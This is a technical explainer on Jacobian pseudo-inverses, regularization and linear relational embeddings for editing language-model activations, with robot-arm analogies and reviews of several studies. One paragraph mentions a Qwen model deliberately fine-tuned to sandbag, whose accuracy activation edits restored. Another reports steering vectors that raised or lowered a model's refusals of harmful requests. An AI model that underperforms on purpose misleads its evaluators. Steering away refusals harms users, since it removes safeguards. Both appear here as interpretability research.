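Even with many outputs, the null space of a language model's Jacobian J is nearly the whole activation space. Tan and colleagues look for one edit shared by many questions, so they stack the questions' Jacobians. Forty four-choice questions give 160 equations, and if these are independent, the null space still has 3,424 of the 3,584 dimensions. A small step in the null space barely changes the outputs included in J, but it can change the logits of other tokens, and a long step can change even the included outputs.

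### Robot arms

Whitney (1969) brought this mathematics to control engineering in *Resolved Motion Rate Control of Manipulators and Human Prostheses*. Whitney wanted the operator of a remote arm or a prosthesis to command hand motion directly, along axes that suit the task. Here the Jacobian converts joint speeds into hand velocity. Hand velocity has six components, three for translation and three for rotation, so an arm with seven joints has one spare degree of freedom.

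Whitney chose the solution that minimizes a weighted sum of squared joint speeds, which gives the formula with M above. Hollerbach and Suh (1986), in *Redundancy Resolution of Manipulators through Torque Optimization*, give two reasons for this choice. Small joint speeds should make the arm easier to control, and squared speed is roughly related to kinetic energy. They add that the relation is exact only if the weights come from the arm's inertia, so the effect of the unweighted pseudo-inverse on the energy is unclear.

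Bailey, Quiocho and Cleghorn, in *Kinematically Redundant Arm Formulations for Coordinated Multiple Arm Implementations*, are more sceptical, regarding the criterion mainly as a convenient way to make the equations solvable. In their simulations of a seven-joint arm, when they made one joint's weight 100 times the others', that joint moved less and most of the others moved more, while the hand followed practically the same path. Multiplying all the weights by 10,000 changed nothing, because a common factor cancels in the formula. The same doubt applies to activation edits, where the shortest edit is easy to compute but there is no particular reason to expect the model to handle it best.

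In 1977 A. Liégeois used the spare motion to reduce a second cost g that depends on the joint angles. Setting z = −k∇g in the general solution, where k is a positive step size, lowers g as far as possible without changing the hand's motion. To keep joints away from their limits, Liégeois chose a cost that grows as each joint leaves the middle of its range.

In *Obstacle Avoidance for Kinematically Redundant Manipulators in Dynamically Varying Environments*, Maciejewski and Klein (1985) gave the spare motion its own target. Their controller finds the point on the arm closest to an obstacle and assigns it a velocity directly away from that obstacle. It first solves for the joint motion that the hand needs, then calculates how that motion already moves the point, and uses the null space to supply the remaining velocity. They chose not to stack both goals in one matrix because the hand's path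 had to take priority. In simulation, a seven-joint arm avoided a moving triangle without leaving its assigned path.

In the three-number example, suppose a third output has gradient (0, 1, 1) and should rise by 3, provided the changes to the first two outputs stay the same. The edit (0, 1, 0) already raises it by 1. Setting the free third number to 2 adds the remaining 2, so the edit becomes (0, 1, 2). If the third output's gradient were (1, 1, 0), changing the third number wouldn't affect it, so an edit in the null space couldn't help.

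Choosing the best solution at each instant can still give bad results over a whole movement. Hollerbach and Suh simulated a three-link arm and used its null space to keep the joint torques as small as possible at every moment. On short movements, this gave much lower torque at the first joint than the plain pseudo-inverse did. On a movement four times as long, the links lined up at high speed, and keeping the hand on its path required extremely high torques. Similar problems occurred on nearly every long path they tried, but only rarely with the plain pseudo-inverse.

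## Ill-conditioning and low-rank inverses

The pseudo-inverse divides by the singular values, so a singular value much smaller than the rest can turn a minor part of the target change into most of the edit.

Suppose a Jacobian has singular values 10, 1 and 0.01, and the target change has components 1, 1 and 0.05 along the matching output directions u₁, u₂ and u₃. The pseudo-inverse divides each component by its singular value, which gives an edit of length about 5.1 with coefficients 0.1, 1 and 5 along the input directions v₁, v₂ and v₃. The third component makes up about 0.1% of the target's squared length but 96% of the edit's. Leaving it out shortens the edit to about 1.0, and the result misses the target by only 0.05.

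### What an inverse magnifies

If the third component of the target is wrong by 0.01, the edit changes by 0.01/0.01 = 1, while the same error in the first component changes it by only 0.001. The *condition number* is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, here 1,000, and a matrix with a large condition number is called *ill-conditioned*. The relative error in the edit is at most the condition number times the relative error in the target. The worst case is a target along u₁ with an error along u₃. For the target (1, 0, 0), the edit has length 0.1, and an error of 0.001 in the third component changes the edit by another 0.1.

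In activation editing, the Jacobian is a more likely source of error than the target, which someone chooses. Suppose the Jacobian is averaged over a few prompts, leaving an error that changes its output by at most 0.01 per unit of edit. By Weyl's inequality, each singular value can then be off by at most 0.01. This hardly matters for a singular value of 10, but if the estimate is 0.01, the true value could be 0.02, which would reduce the required coefficient from 5 to 2.5. The true value could also be zero, in which case no edit can produce that part of the target.

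Nonlinearity adds to the problem. The curvature bound ½M‖d‖² grows with the square of the edit's length. With M = 0.02, the true output could differ from the linear prediction by up to 0.26 for the full edit, but only 0.01 for the short one. Dropping the third component adds an error of 0.05, so the "exact" solution can easily end up further from the target than the short edit.

Measurements on real models show wide ranges of sensitivity. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found condition numbers between 50 and 3,727 for a matrix they call the steering Hessian. It holds the second derivatives of a loss with respect to a steering vector, and the loss is low when the model gives a chosen first token a high probability. They estimated only 40 of at least 3,584 eigenvalues, so the full range is probably wider. *FishBack* reports condition numbers of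 around 10⁷ in GPT-2 Small for a matrix that measures how far an edit moves the model's predictions. J enters both matrices twice, so their eigenvalues behave roughly like squared singular values of J. The comparable ratios for J are the square roots of these condition numbers, about 7 to 61 for the steering Hessian and several thousand for the *FishBack* matrix.

### Truncation and damping

The *truncated pseudo-inverse* keeps the m largest singular values and ignores the rest:

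Jₘ⁺ = (1/σ₁)v₁u₁ᵀ + … + (1/σₘ)vₘuₘᵀ

*Tikhonov regularization* keeps every direction but penalizes long edits. It minimizes ‖Jd − y‖² + λ‖d‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Along one singular direction, with target component y and edit coefficient c, this means minimizing (σc − y)² + λc². Setting the derivative to zero gives

c = σ/(σ² + λ) · y

With λ = 0.01, the third coefficient in the example falls from 5 to about 0.05, while the others barely change. The multiplier σ/(σ² + λ) is largest at σ = √λ, where it equals 1/(2√λ). Errors in the target can therefore grow by at most a factor of 5, compared with 100 for the full inverse.

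Roboticists such as Buss call the same method damped least squares. When a robot arm is stretched almost straight, moving the hand along the line of the arm requires very fast joint movements. Damping slows the joints but adds a small error to the hand's path.

Both methods multiply each coefficient of the full inverse by a *filter factor* between 0 and 1. Gradient descent on the squared error also does this if it starts from zero and stops early, as the table shows for the running example.

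| Method | Filter factor | Edit coefficients | Edit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| full inverse | 1 | 0.1, 1, 5 | 5.1 |
| truncation to two directions | 1 for the two largest σ, otherwise 0 | 0.1, 1, 0 | 1.0 |
| Tikhonov, λ = 0.01 | σ²/(σ² + λ) | 0.1, 0.99, 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 500 steps of gradient descent, step size η = 0.01 | 1 − (1 − ησ²)⁵⁰⁰ | 0.1, 0.99, 0.0025 | 1.0 |

The last three edits all miss the target by about 0.05. Gradient descent would eventually reach the full inverse, but converging along the third direction would take on the order of a million steps.

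In *The truncated SVD as a method for regularization* (1987), Per Christian Hansen compared truncation with Tikhonov regularization and recommended truncation for ill-conditioned matrices with a clear gap between large and small singular values. Without such a gap, a slight change in J can change which directions truncation keeps. For example, if the fifth and sixth singular values are nearly equal, the change can swap their order, and a rule that keeps five directions then replaces the fifth with the sixth.

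Theory also favours truncation in linear regression. *Principal Component Regression Dominates all Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression* (Kim, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that truncation at the best threshold is at most a constant factor worse than any filter whose factors lie between 0 and 1 and never fall as the singular value rises. On some problems, it beats both Tikhonov regularization and gradient descent by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the sample size. Tikhonov regularization can do worse because a penalty strong enough to suppress many weak directions also shrinks the moderately strong ones. In the example, λ = 1 would halve the second coefficient.

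Tan and colleagues cite this result to support truncation for edits shared by many prompts. Each row of their stacked Jacobian, one per logit, corresponds to a data point, and the desired change in that logit corresponds to the measured response. An edit is good if it also works on prompts outside the sample. But the main theorem assumes independent Gaussian data points, and the four logits of one question aren't independent. It also assumes the best possible threshold, which nobody knows in advance. The theorem doesn't apply to an edit for a single prompt, because there is no sample to generalize from.

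### Choosing the cut-off

The simplest rule is to fix the rank. Tan and colleagues keep five directions in their main experiments, and also tried keeping every singular value above one tenth of the largest. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a threshold such as 10⁻² to define a Jacobian's effective rank, and puts that rank well below the dimension of the residual stream.

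A third option in Tan and colleagues' work is the *participation ratio*, which estimates the number of important directions from the spectrum itself:

PR = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is n. In the running example it is 1.02, which rounds to one direction. The one-tenth rule also keeps one direction, because the second singular value is exactly at the cut-off, not above it. With one direction, the edit misses the target by 1.0, about 70% of the target's length. Both rules depend only on J, so they can discard a direction needed to reach the target. On a Qwen model fine-tuned to sandbag, the participation ratio kept fewer than five directions, even with 40 labelled questions. The edited model answered 37% of new questions correctly, compared with at least 93% when Tan and colleagues kept five.

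Damping requires choosing a strength, λ, instead of a rank. A fixed λ has different effects on activations of different scales, so *FishBack* sets λ to the median positive eigenvalue of its matrix. If every activation doubled, the eigenvalues and λ would both shrink by a factor of four, and the computed edit would double. This damping is heavy, since the filter factor is one half at the median and lower for smaller eigenvalues. Even so, the damped direction can be so far from the gradient of the concept score that reaching the target takes impractically long steps. *FishBack* therefore also fixes the share of each step that lies along the gradient.

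The *L-curve*, an older diagnostic from numerical analysis, plots the length of the edit against the remaining error, on logarithmic axes, for a range of cut-offs. A good cut-off lies near the corner of the curve. In the example, keeping one, two or three directions gives lengths of 0.1, 1.0 and 5.1 and errors of 1.0, 0.05 and 0. Adding the third direction removes the last 0.05 of error but makes the edit about five times as long, so the corner is at two directions.

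The *discrete Picard condition* requires the target's components to shrink faster than the singular values, on average. Otherwise the coefficients of the inverse grow, as they do in the example, from 0.1 to 1 to 5. In a classical problem such as sharpening a blurred photograph, this growth usually means that measurement noise dominates the solution. For a target that someone specified, it may only mean that the model responds weakly to part of the requested change.

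The condition is more informative when the target is the difference between two outputs that the model produced, as in the experiments of Hernandez and colleagues. If the linear map were exact, the component of that difference along uᵢ would equal σᵢ times the component of the difference between the two activations along vᵢ. The inverse divides by σᵢ, so none of its coefficients could exceed the distance between the activations. A larger coefficient must come from nonlinearity or from an error in the matrix.

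The most direct way to choose the rank is to try several and see which edits work. Hernandez and colleagues searched over ranks separately for each relation, and edit success rose up to a rank of about 256 before falling. Such a search should use held-out prompts if the edit is meant for new ones. The full inverse tends to score best on the prompts used to compute the edit because it satisfies their targets exactly to first order.

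### Matrices too large to write out

Lanczos iteration can find the strongest directions without computing all of J. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp described a randomized alternative in 2011. It starts by multiplying J by a few dozen random edits, using one forward product for each. The strong directions dominate the resulting output changes. In the example, an edit with components (1, 1, 1) produces an output change of (10, 1, 0.01). The output changes from the random edits therefore span nearly the same space as the strongest output directions.

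The method then builds a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space. Backward products give QᵀJ, which has as many rows as there were random edits. The singular value decomposition of this small matrix approximates the leading part of the decomposition of J. With 70 random edits, this takes 70 forward and 70 backward products, compared with 4,096 backward passes to compute the full matrix in Llama 3.1 8B.

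*FishBack* applies a version of this to its own matrix in two models with 8 billion parameters. It uses 70 random vectors to find 50 directions, and the extra 20 make the result more accurate. The computation takes 140 products with the matrix, each of which needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the later layers. *FishBack* does this once per prompt and keeps the Jacobian fixed for all 30 steering steps. Recomputing it at every step took about 30 times as much compute and gave less accurate results.

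This shortcut makes the choice of rank harder to check. The result omits the weakest directions, so there is no way to test whether including them would have helped.

### Whether the small directions are noise

Hernandez and colleagues argue that a full inverse is "dominated by noisy smaller singular values", which obscure the meaningful ones. When they varied the rank, the accuracy of forward predictions stayed stable at the high ranks where edits failed more often. But the same pattern could appear even if every singular value were accurate, because small singular values contribute little to a forward prediction, and dividing by them gives long edits for which the linear approximation may fail.

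The directions with small singular values could be errors in estimating the matrix, real but specific to the prompts used to compute it, or real and useful on other prompts too. A test edit could distinguish these cases by adding to the activation a small multiple of v, an input direction with small singular value σ, and measuring how far the output moves along the corresponding output direction u.

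| If the direction is … | On the prompt used to compute J | On new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| estimation error | the output doesn't move as σ predicts | no consistent effect |
| specific to the prompt | the output moves as predicted | the effect disappears or changes sign |
| useful in general | the output moves as predicted | the effect is similar and in the wanted direction |

Estimation error is an unlikely explanation when automatic differentiation computes the Jacobian at a single activation, because the result differs from the true matrix only by rounding. It is a more likely explanation for fitted maps and matrices computed with frozen gates. Hernandez and colleagues average Jacobians over eight examples, assuming that deviations from a common linear map cancel out. Each Jacobian is accurate for its own prompt, so the error in the average consists almost entirely of prompt-specific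 effects that did not cancel.

Tan and colleagues suspect that the small directions are specific to the labelled questions, and their results support this. When they used all the directions and recomputed the Jacobian along the way, every labelled question's logits ended within 0.5 of their targets in 179 of 180 runs with at least four questions. The small directions helped to control those logits, so they can't be mere estimation error. But with 40 labelled questions, the full inverse averaged 0.92 accuracy on those questions and only 0.61 on new ones, while an inverse using only five directions averaged 0.84 and 0.85.

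Selection may explain part of this gap. A direction gets a small singular value because the model's outputs on the labelled questions happen to change little along it, and its outputs on new questions may change more. In the running example, a step of 5 along v₃ changes the outputs by only 0.05, but on a new prompt with a sensitivity of 0.2 in that direction, it would change them by 1. Applying only the small directions to new questions would have tested this directly, but Tan and colleagues didn't do so.

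If directions with small singular values are specific to a prompt, those with large ones should be shared across prompts, but the evidence is mixed. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 single-layer Jacobians from Gemma-2-2B, using a score that equals 1 when the leading directions match perfectly. Jacobians from unrelated prompts scored about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in between. For prompts about the same concept, the middle layers scored about 0.5. The score compares the output directions u, whereas an edit moves along the input directions v, and the score leaves out the small singular values. Directions with large singular values can also be specific to a prompt, as the bridge-related ones in Golden's detached Jacobian seem to be.

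Azizi and colleagues argue, nearly opposite to the usual view, that the most sensitive directions have effects that vary erratically from prompt to prompt, while weak directions have small but consistent effects. They took difference-of-means vectors for four behaviours in three models and removed the component along the 15 most sensitive directions. This removed only about 1–5% of the squared length, yet it improved the generated text in all 25 conditions they tested. For example, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. A vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered this to 36–44%, depending on the layer, but the same vector without the sensitive component raised it to 88–98%.

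They also report that steering with the sensitive component alone had the wrong effect on 53% to 100% of inputs. This is weaker evidence, because they counted an input as wrong whenever the unwanted token was more probable than the wanted one after steering, even if it already was before. Random directions had the wrong effect on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. The weak component did much better, with no wrong effects in 1,000 evaluations of one sentiment vector. However, "weak" means the bottom 15 of the 40 directions they estimated, which needn't be among the weakest of the thousands in the model.

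These results don't rule out a truncated inverse. A difference of means can have any coefficient along a sensitive direction, whereas an inverse computes that coefficient from the target and keeps it small when σ is large. Tan and colleagues' five directions are the ones with the strongest combined effect on up to 40 questions, and edits along them did transfer. Still, an edit computed from the leading directions of a single prompt could have the erratic effects that Azizi and colleagues describe.

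A singular value measures only how far the chosen outputs move, so the desired change can have a small singular value. In the earlier example with the logits of "8" and "6", truncating to one direction would keep only the direction that raises both logits equally. That direction contributes nothing to swapping them, so the computed edit would be zero.

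## Changing a model's answer by inverting a relation

Editing a language model with an inverted Jacobian began in 2023, when Hernandez and colleagues used the inverse to test their account of how a model recalls facts, such as that Miles Davis played the trumpet.

### A relation as a matrix and a constant

A *relation* is a type of fact, such as "plays the instrument" or "has the capital", that links a subject to an object. Earlier research suggests that a model's early layers collect information about the subject in the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name. Later layers then carry the attribute needed to complete the prompt to the final position, where the model predicts the next word.

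Let s be the activation at the subject's last token after some middle layer, and let o be the final-layer vector at the end of the prompt. The hypothesis is that for a fixed relation, the computation F that leads from s to o is close to

o ≈ βWs + b

where W is a matrix, b is a constant vector and β is a number that corrects the slope. Hernandez and colleagues call this map a *linear relational embedding*, a term that Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton coined for an earlier kind of neural network.

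Eight example facts are enough to estimate W and b. For each example subject sᵢ, the researchers computed the Jacobian Jᵢ of the final vector with respect to the subject's activation. They put the other seven facts in front of the prompt so that the model would recognize the relation. Then they averaged:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

Eight examples can be enough to estimate the matrix because each example's Jacobian is already a complete matrix. In GPT-J, the open 6-billion-parameter model that Hernandez and colleagues used most, the matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Eight examples would be too few for a regression, which would have to infer nearly 17 million entries from eight pairs of vectors. When Hernandez and colleagues fitted a regression to the same eight examples, it predicted the model's answers less well than the Jacobian method did. Adding a constant to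 s without any matrix also did worse.

Their dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, including capitals, CEOs, past tenses and gender stereotypes about occupations. They tested only facts that GPT-J got right, and counted a prediction as correct if the map and the full model ranked the same token first. They found robust maps for 48% of the relations, and the average score across all 47 was 0.59.

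The map can recover facts that the model doesn't output. When a prompt contains two statements that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J completes a third with "Oslo" too. On 11,891 prompts of this kind, GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the subject's activation in the same prompts gave the true answer 54% of the time.

### From trumpet to guitar

To test whether the later layers really work this way, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. Suppose that it holds for two subjects, one with activation s and output o, the other with activation s′ and output o′. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant:

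o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

The two outputs therefore determine how the two activations differ, at least along the directions that W doesn't map to zero. The edit is

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

where W† is a truncated pseudo-inverse.

The researchers first run GPT-J on the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which it completes with "trumpet", and record the final-layer vector o. They then run it on "Cat Stevens plays the", which it completes with "guitar", and record the final-layer vector o′. Cat Stevens is the *donor*, but the formula uses only the output vector from his run. Multiplying o′ − o by W† gives Δs. The researchers run the first prompt again, add Δs to the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis", and compute the later layers from the edited activation. The edit succeeds if "guitar" is now the most probable next token. In their example, the model continued with "guitar live with his band".

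Across the 47 relations, edits succeeded 81% of the time on average. The success rate changed little when the researchers reworded the prompt. Four ways of asking for a country's capital gave rates between 92% and 94%.

If the map is right, adding Δs should have the same effect as replacing s with s′, the donor's own activation. Hernandez and colleagues also tested this replacement as an upper bound. In the relations they plotted layer by layer, the computed edit worked about as well as the replacement and weakened at similar depths. They also tried overwriting s with the donor's final vector o′, and with the row of the unembedding matrix for the new answer. Neither behaved like the computed edit, so the edit doesn't work simply by writing "guitar" at the position of "Miles Davis".

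Both the computed edit and the donor's activation stop working in deep layers. For example, changing the stream after layer 20 leaves the original subject in place at layers 1 to 19, and attention may already have carried information about it to later positions.

### The rank and the length of the edit

The target here is a whole final-layer vector rather than a handful of logits, so W has thousands of singular values, many of them small. Hernandez and colleagues searched for the layer and rank that gave the best edits for each relation. The best rank varied from 17, for the gender of a first name, to 243, for antonyms. Even rank 243 leaves out 94% of the directions. All the chosen ranks are below about 256, where edit success began to fall.

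The length of the edit is harder to get right, because the averaged Jacobian underestimates how fast the output changes between subjects. To measure this, the researchers moved in a straight line from one subject's activation to another's and added up the true rate of change along the way. They compared the total with the change that W predicts:

| Relation | True change divided by predicted change |
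|---|---|
| athlete's sport | 2.5 |
| object's category | 3.1 |
| country's capital | 4.2 |
| birthplace suggested by a name | 4.3 |

The slope is therefore much steeper between two subjects than at either subject, as one would expect if each subject's activation sits in its own basin.

The factor β compensates for the shallow slope. Hernandez and colleagues used a single value for each model, and setting it to 2.25 in GPT-J raised the average prediction score from 0.43 to 0.59. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) describes another reason why scaling helps. Without scaling, the average output of the example subjects dominates, and the map returns much the same answer for every subject. A larger β gives more weight to what distinguishes each subject.

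A steeper slope should shorten the required edit, Δs, to W†(o′ − o) divided by β. Hernandez and colleagues found that edits needed to be longer, so they left out the division. This makes every edit in GPT-J 2.25 times as long as their corrected map implies. They don't explain why the extra length helps. It may make up for the parts of the target that truncation discards, or for information about the original subject that reaches later positions through the unedited layers.

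### Edits that work where predictions fail

Prediction scores and edit success go together across relations, with a correlation of 0.84, but edit success is nearly always higher. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Map predicts the model's answer | Edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjective to superlative | 79 | 93% | 99% |
| country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
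| person to instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| food to country | 26 | 51% | 97% |
| city to country | 21 | 44% | 89% |
| task to tool | 51 | 29% | 76% |
| star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The map gets the country of a city wrong more than half the time, yet it produces edits that work 89% of the time. Part of the reason is that the constant b cancels out of the formula for the edit. An error in b shifts every prediction and can make the wrong token rank first, but it doesn't affect the edit. Both o and o′ come from real runs of the model, so the edit depends only on how well W describes differences between subjects.

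Editing also requires less of the map than prediction does. To predict an answer, the map must approximate all the later layers. After an edit, the model still runs those layers, and they can produce the intended answer from a roughly correct activation. If activations for different answers lie in separate basins, the edit would only need to move the activation somewhere into the right basin.

The comparison also favours edits because the researchers picked each relation's layer and rank to maximize edit success. When they optimized for prediction instead, the correlation between the two scores fell to 0.74.

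The method still works poorly for company CEOs. GPT-J correctly names the heads of dozens of companies, yet neither the Jacobian map nor any of the alternatives predicted more than 6% of its answers, and fewer than a third of the edits worked. Parents' names gave similar results. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations with so many possible answers don't fit into a linear code at a single layer, and that the model retrieves the answers through a more complicated process over several layers. Eight examples may also be too few. They cover at most eight of the 287 CEOs, and the difference between two CEOs outside the examples may lie mostly in directions that the averaged Jacobian captures badly.

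The relation between stars and their constellations is the clearest exception to the general pattern, because the edits did worse than the predictions. The number of possible answers can't fully explain this, since there were only 31 constellations.

### From relation maps to concept directions

The edit for Miles Davis is specific to one subject and one donor. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the same inverse to compute one reusable direction for each answer, for example "located in France". They call it a *linear relational concept*:

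v = average of W†(o − b), rescaled to length 1

The average covers the training examples with that answer. W† has rank 192. In a sweep over ranks on Llama2-7b, performance peaked at about 200, close to the best ranks in the original experiments.

Chanin and colleagues also changed what o stands for. The original map ends at the final layer, where the vector mainly serves to predict the answer's first token. They instead averaged the activations over all the answer's tokens at an intermediate layer, number 21 of 32 in Llama2-7b. This lets the map distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton", which begin with the same token. They took the subject's activation from layer 17.

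To make the model place Paris in Germany, they subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany:

Δh = β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the current activation, and β now sets the size of the edit. With their β of 0.075 for Llama2-7b, and two directions at right angles, the edit is about 11% as long as the activation. They apply it at the subject's last token in every layer, so that no unedited layer passes information about the original subject to later positions.

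Their tests covered 39 of the 47 relations. They excluded relations such as capitals, where each answer belongs to only one subject, because no example would remain for testing. They compared their directions with those from a support vector machine, a standard classifier trained to separate the activations for different answers, and with the average activation for each answer.

| Source of the directions | Edit success, Llama2-7b | Edit success, GPT-J |
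|---|---|---|
| inverted relation map | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| inverted map, final layer and first token only | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| support vector machine | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| averaged activations | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Using the intermediate layer instead of the final layer made no difference to edits in Llama2-7b and gave slightly worse edits in GPT-J. It did make the directions better classifiers, raising accuracy on Llama2-7b from 0.74 to 0.81.

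These success rates aren't comparable with the 0.81 that Hernandez and colleagues report. Chanin and colleagues count an edit as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. If an edit left the new answer, "Germany", at 2%, the old answer, "France", at 1% and some other word at 60%, they would count it as a success, but Hernandez and colleagues would count it as a failure.

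### How close this is to a difference of means

The weakest method in the table, averaged activations, is a difference of means except that it rescales each average to length 1 before subtracting.

The inverted map is more closely related to it than the scores suggest. Let s̄ and ō be the average activation and the average output for one answer, and s̄′ and ō′ those for another. If the relation map were exact, with β = 1, then ō′ − ō would equal W(s̄′ − s̄), and inverting would give

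W†(ō′ − ō) = W†W(s̄′ − s̄)

The matrix W†W keeps the part of a vector that lies along the 192 retained input directions and removes the rest. In the ideal case, the inverted map therefore computes a difference of means and filters out differences between German and French cities that don't affect the answer, such as the typical length of their names.

That would explain an advantage over plain averages, but the rescaling may also account for some of the gap. Average activations tend to share a large component, so they are nearly parallel, and their difference is short once they are rescaled to unit length. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 differ by a vector of length 0.32, compared with 1.41 for two at right angles. Chanin and colleagues report one edit strength, β, for each model, not one for each method. If they used the same β for the averages, those edits could have been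 several times shorter than the others. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each method.

The same algebra may explain a result that puzzled the researchers. When they estimated the map from a single example, edits succeeded 70% of the time if that example had a different answer from the concept, but only 31% if it had the same answer. With a single example, b equals o − Js. If that example also supplies the output for the concept, then o − b = Js, and the direction becomes J†Js. This is the example subject's own activation with the weaker directions removed, so the inverse adds no information about how one answer differs from another. If the example has a different answer, the formula still includes the difference between the two outputs.

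### One token and one donor

Hernandez and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. This doesn't matter for most relations, because their answers begin with different tokens. But the 69 universities in their dataset have only 37 distinct first tokens in GPT-J, and the 962 mothers' names have 380. An edit meant to change someone's university to the University of Chicago counts as successful if the model produces "University". This makes the 91% edit success for universities hard to interpret. Rohweder and colleagues found that the top answer from OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

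The years in which US presidents were born or elected were an extreme case. At first, the map agreed with the model every time, because the tokenizer separates the space from the digits and both predicted only the space. Moving the space into the prompt reduced agreement to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years.

To change "trumpet" to "guitar", the method also needs a donor, meaning a subject for whom the model already answers "guitar". Inserting the donor's activation directly is simpler, needs no Jacobian, and served as the upper bound in the original tests. Inverting the relation therefore has little advantage over copying as a way to change answers. Its value is in showing that a linear map can reconstruct the part of the activation that matters from the outputs alone.

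Chanin and colleagues' method removes the need for a donor for each edit, but it needs at least one training example for every answer. Neither method can target an answer that the model has never given.

### Which relations have a usable map

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) later repeated these measurements on 25 factual relations and three models, two of them from the OLMo family, whose training text is public. Edit success depended strongly on the training data. In OLMo-7B, it had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in that text.

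Average edit success exceeded 0.9 once subject and object had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. These thresholds held early in training as well as at the end. They also help explain why only 44% of OLMo-7B's constellation edits worked, since stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, so it must have some way of recalling these facts that a single linear map doesn't capture.

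Merullo and colleagues also found that examples the model answers wrongly give equally good maps. This suggests that the Jacobian captures how the model looks up an attribute, whether or not the result is correct.

CEOs are probably difficult partly because they are rarely mentioned, but there are also many of them, and the two causes are hard to separate. On OLMo-3-7B, the map still predicted only 5% of the model's answers for CEOs, against 88% for capitals. Across 28 relations, Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.46 between prediction scores and how often the subject and object appear in the same document. That is much weaker than the result for edits, although the models, relations and ways of counting differ.

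They got a better forecast, with a correlation of 0.74, from a Jacobian that isn't specific to any relation. They computed it on the prompt "{} is known for", with subjects of the same type in the blank, and applied it to each subject's activation. Then they checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to a question about the relation. Relations tend to have good maps when their answers already rank highly with this neutral prompt. The correlation was lower in six other models, between 0.43 and 0.69. Relations with nearly unique answers, such as CEOs and parents, did even worse than forecast.

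Grammatical relations are the easiest to edit. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested how well the map works with W alone, the only part that an edit inverts. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, W alone matched GPT-J's answer 90% of the time, and the full map 95%. On the other relations, the scores were 40% and 61%. In Llama-7b, W alone also did nearly as well as the full map on plurals in several other languages. Xia and Kalita didn't test edits, but their findings fit the original edit results, which had success rates of 94% to 99% for comparatives, superlatives and past tenses.

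A similar divide appears in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026), which covers older word vectors and two BERT-type models. Relations between word forms were almost perfectly linear, while semantic and factual relations had much larger errors.

The linear structure also appears outside transformers. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, estimated relation maps in Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent model without attention. The maps reproduced more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 factual relations, compared with 11 in a transformer of the same size. In both models, the maps failed on relations with many possible answers.

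The information may be present even when a map fails. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that linear maps fitted to much more data per relation can recover the output embeddings of answers, including answers about people and companies. But because these maps are fitted, the result doesn't show that inverting one would change the model's answer.

A good linear map doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows the facts either. Chanin and colleagues point out that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost anyone called Eastwood, even if the person is invented. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) finds the same tendency on a larger scale. When asked about made-up subjects, four instruction-tuned models were more likely to invent an answer for the more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. A linear map returns something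 plausible for any input, and the models may be doing the same.

### Other facts about the same subject

Hernandez and colleagues read the continuations after some edits and found them fluent, but they asked the edited model only about the relation they had changed. They didn't check, for example, whether the model still gave Miles Davis's birthplace as Illinois after an edit made him a guitarist. One of their examples suggests that an edit can change more than the intended relation. They edited the verb "close" so that the model gave its past tense as "walked". No change to the model's grammar would turn "close" into "walked", so the edit seems to have replaced one verb with another. The formula also suggests broader changes, since Δs approximates the entire difference between the two subjects along the directions it keeps.

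Later studies of the maps strengthen the doubt. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues trained a map for each relation, instead of computing it from Jacobians, and applied it to the subjects of every other relation. Many of the maps were interchangeable. For example, the map from occupations to stereotypical gender predicted the gender associated with character traits better than the map trained for that purpose. The maps from landmarks to their countries and from countries to their languages also worked to some extent on each other's subjects.

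Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as country or gender, rather than one specific relation. Because the maps overlap in this way, they could compress 47 of them, containing 788 million numbers in total, into fewer than one million numbers without a significant loss of accuracy. An edit that inverts a "country" map would therefore probably change several country-related facts together.

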